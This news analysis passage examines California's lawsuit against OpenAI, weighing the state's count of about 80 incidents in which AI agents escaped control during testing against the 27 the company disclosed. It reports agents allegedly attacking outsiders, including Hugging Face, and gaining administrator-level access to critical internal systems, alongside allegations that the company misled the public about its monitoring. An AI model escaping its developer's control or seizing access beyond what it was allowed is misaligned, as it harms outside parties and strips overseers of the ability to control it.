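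According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Rijo reports that, by the state's count, the company had disclosed only 27 such incidents. In its announcement, Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack one of "at least 80 cyber incidents". The complaint doesn't support that phrase, because an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone, and the state describes only some of the 80 as attacks on outsiders. The 80 also include events inside the company, such as one in which agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

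The state also accuses OpenAI of holding back what it knows. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that the company's answers to the subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Mint reports that OpenAI had published a policy on 16 September of leaning towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". The gap between 27 and 80 doesn't by itself show that the company broke that promise, since some of the 80 may have been trivial or still under review, but outsiders can't check without details of the others.

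OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, citing its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. He also complained that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI, and the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta give that some support. But beyond the agents' escape, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings and misled the public about its monitoring, and other companies' accidents don't rebut those claims. None of the allegations had been proven when the suit was filed.
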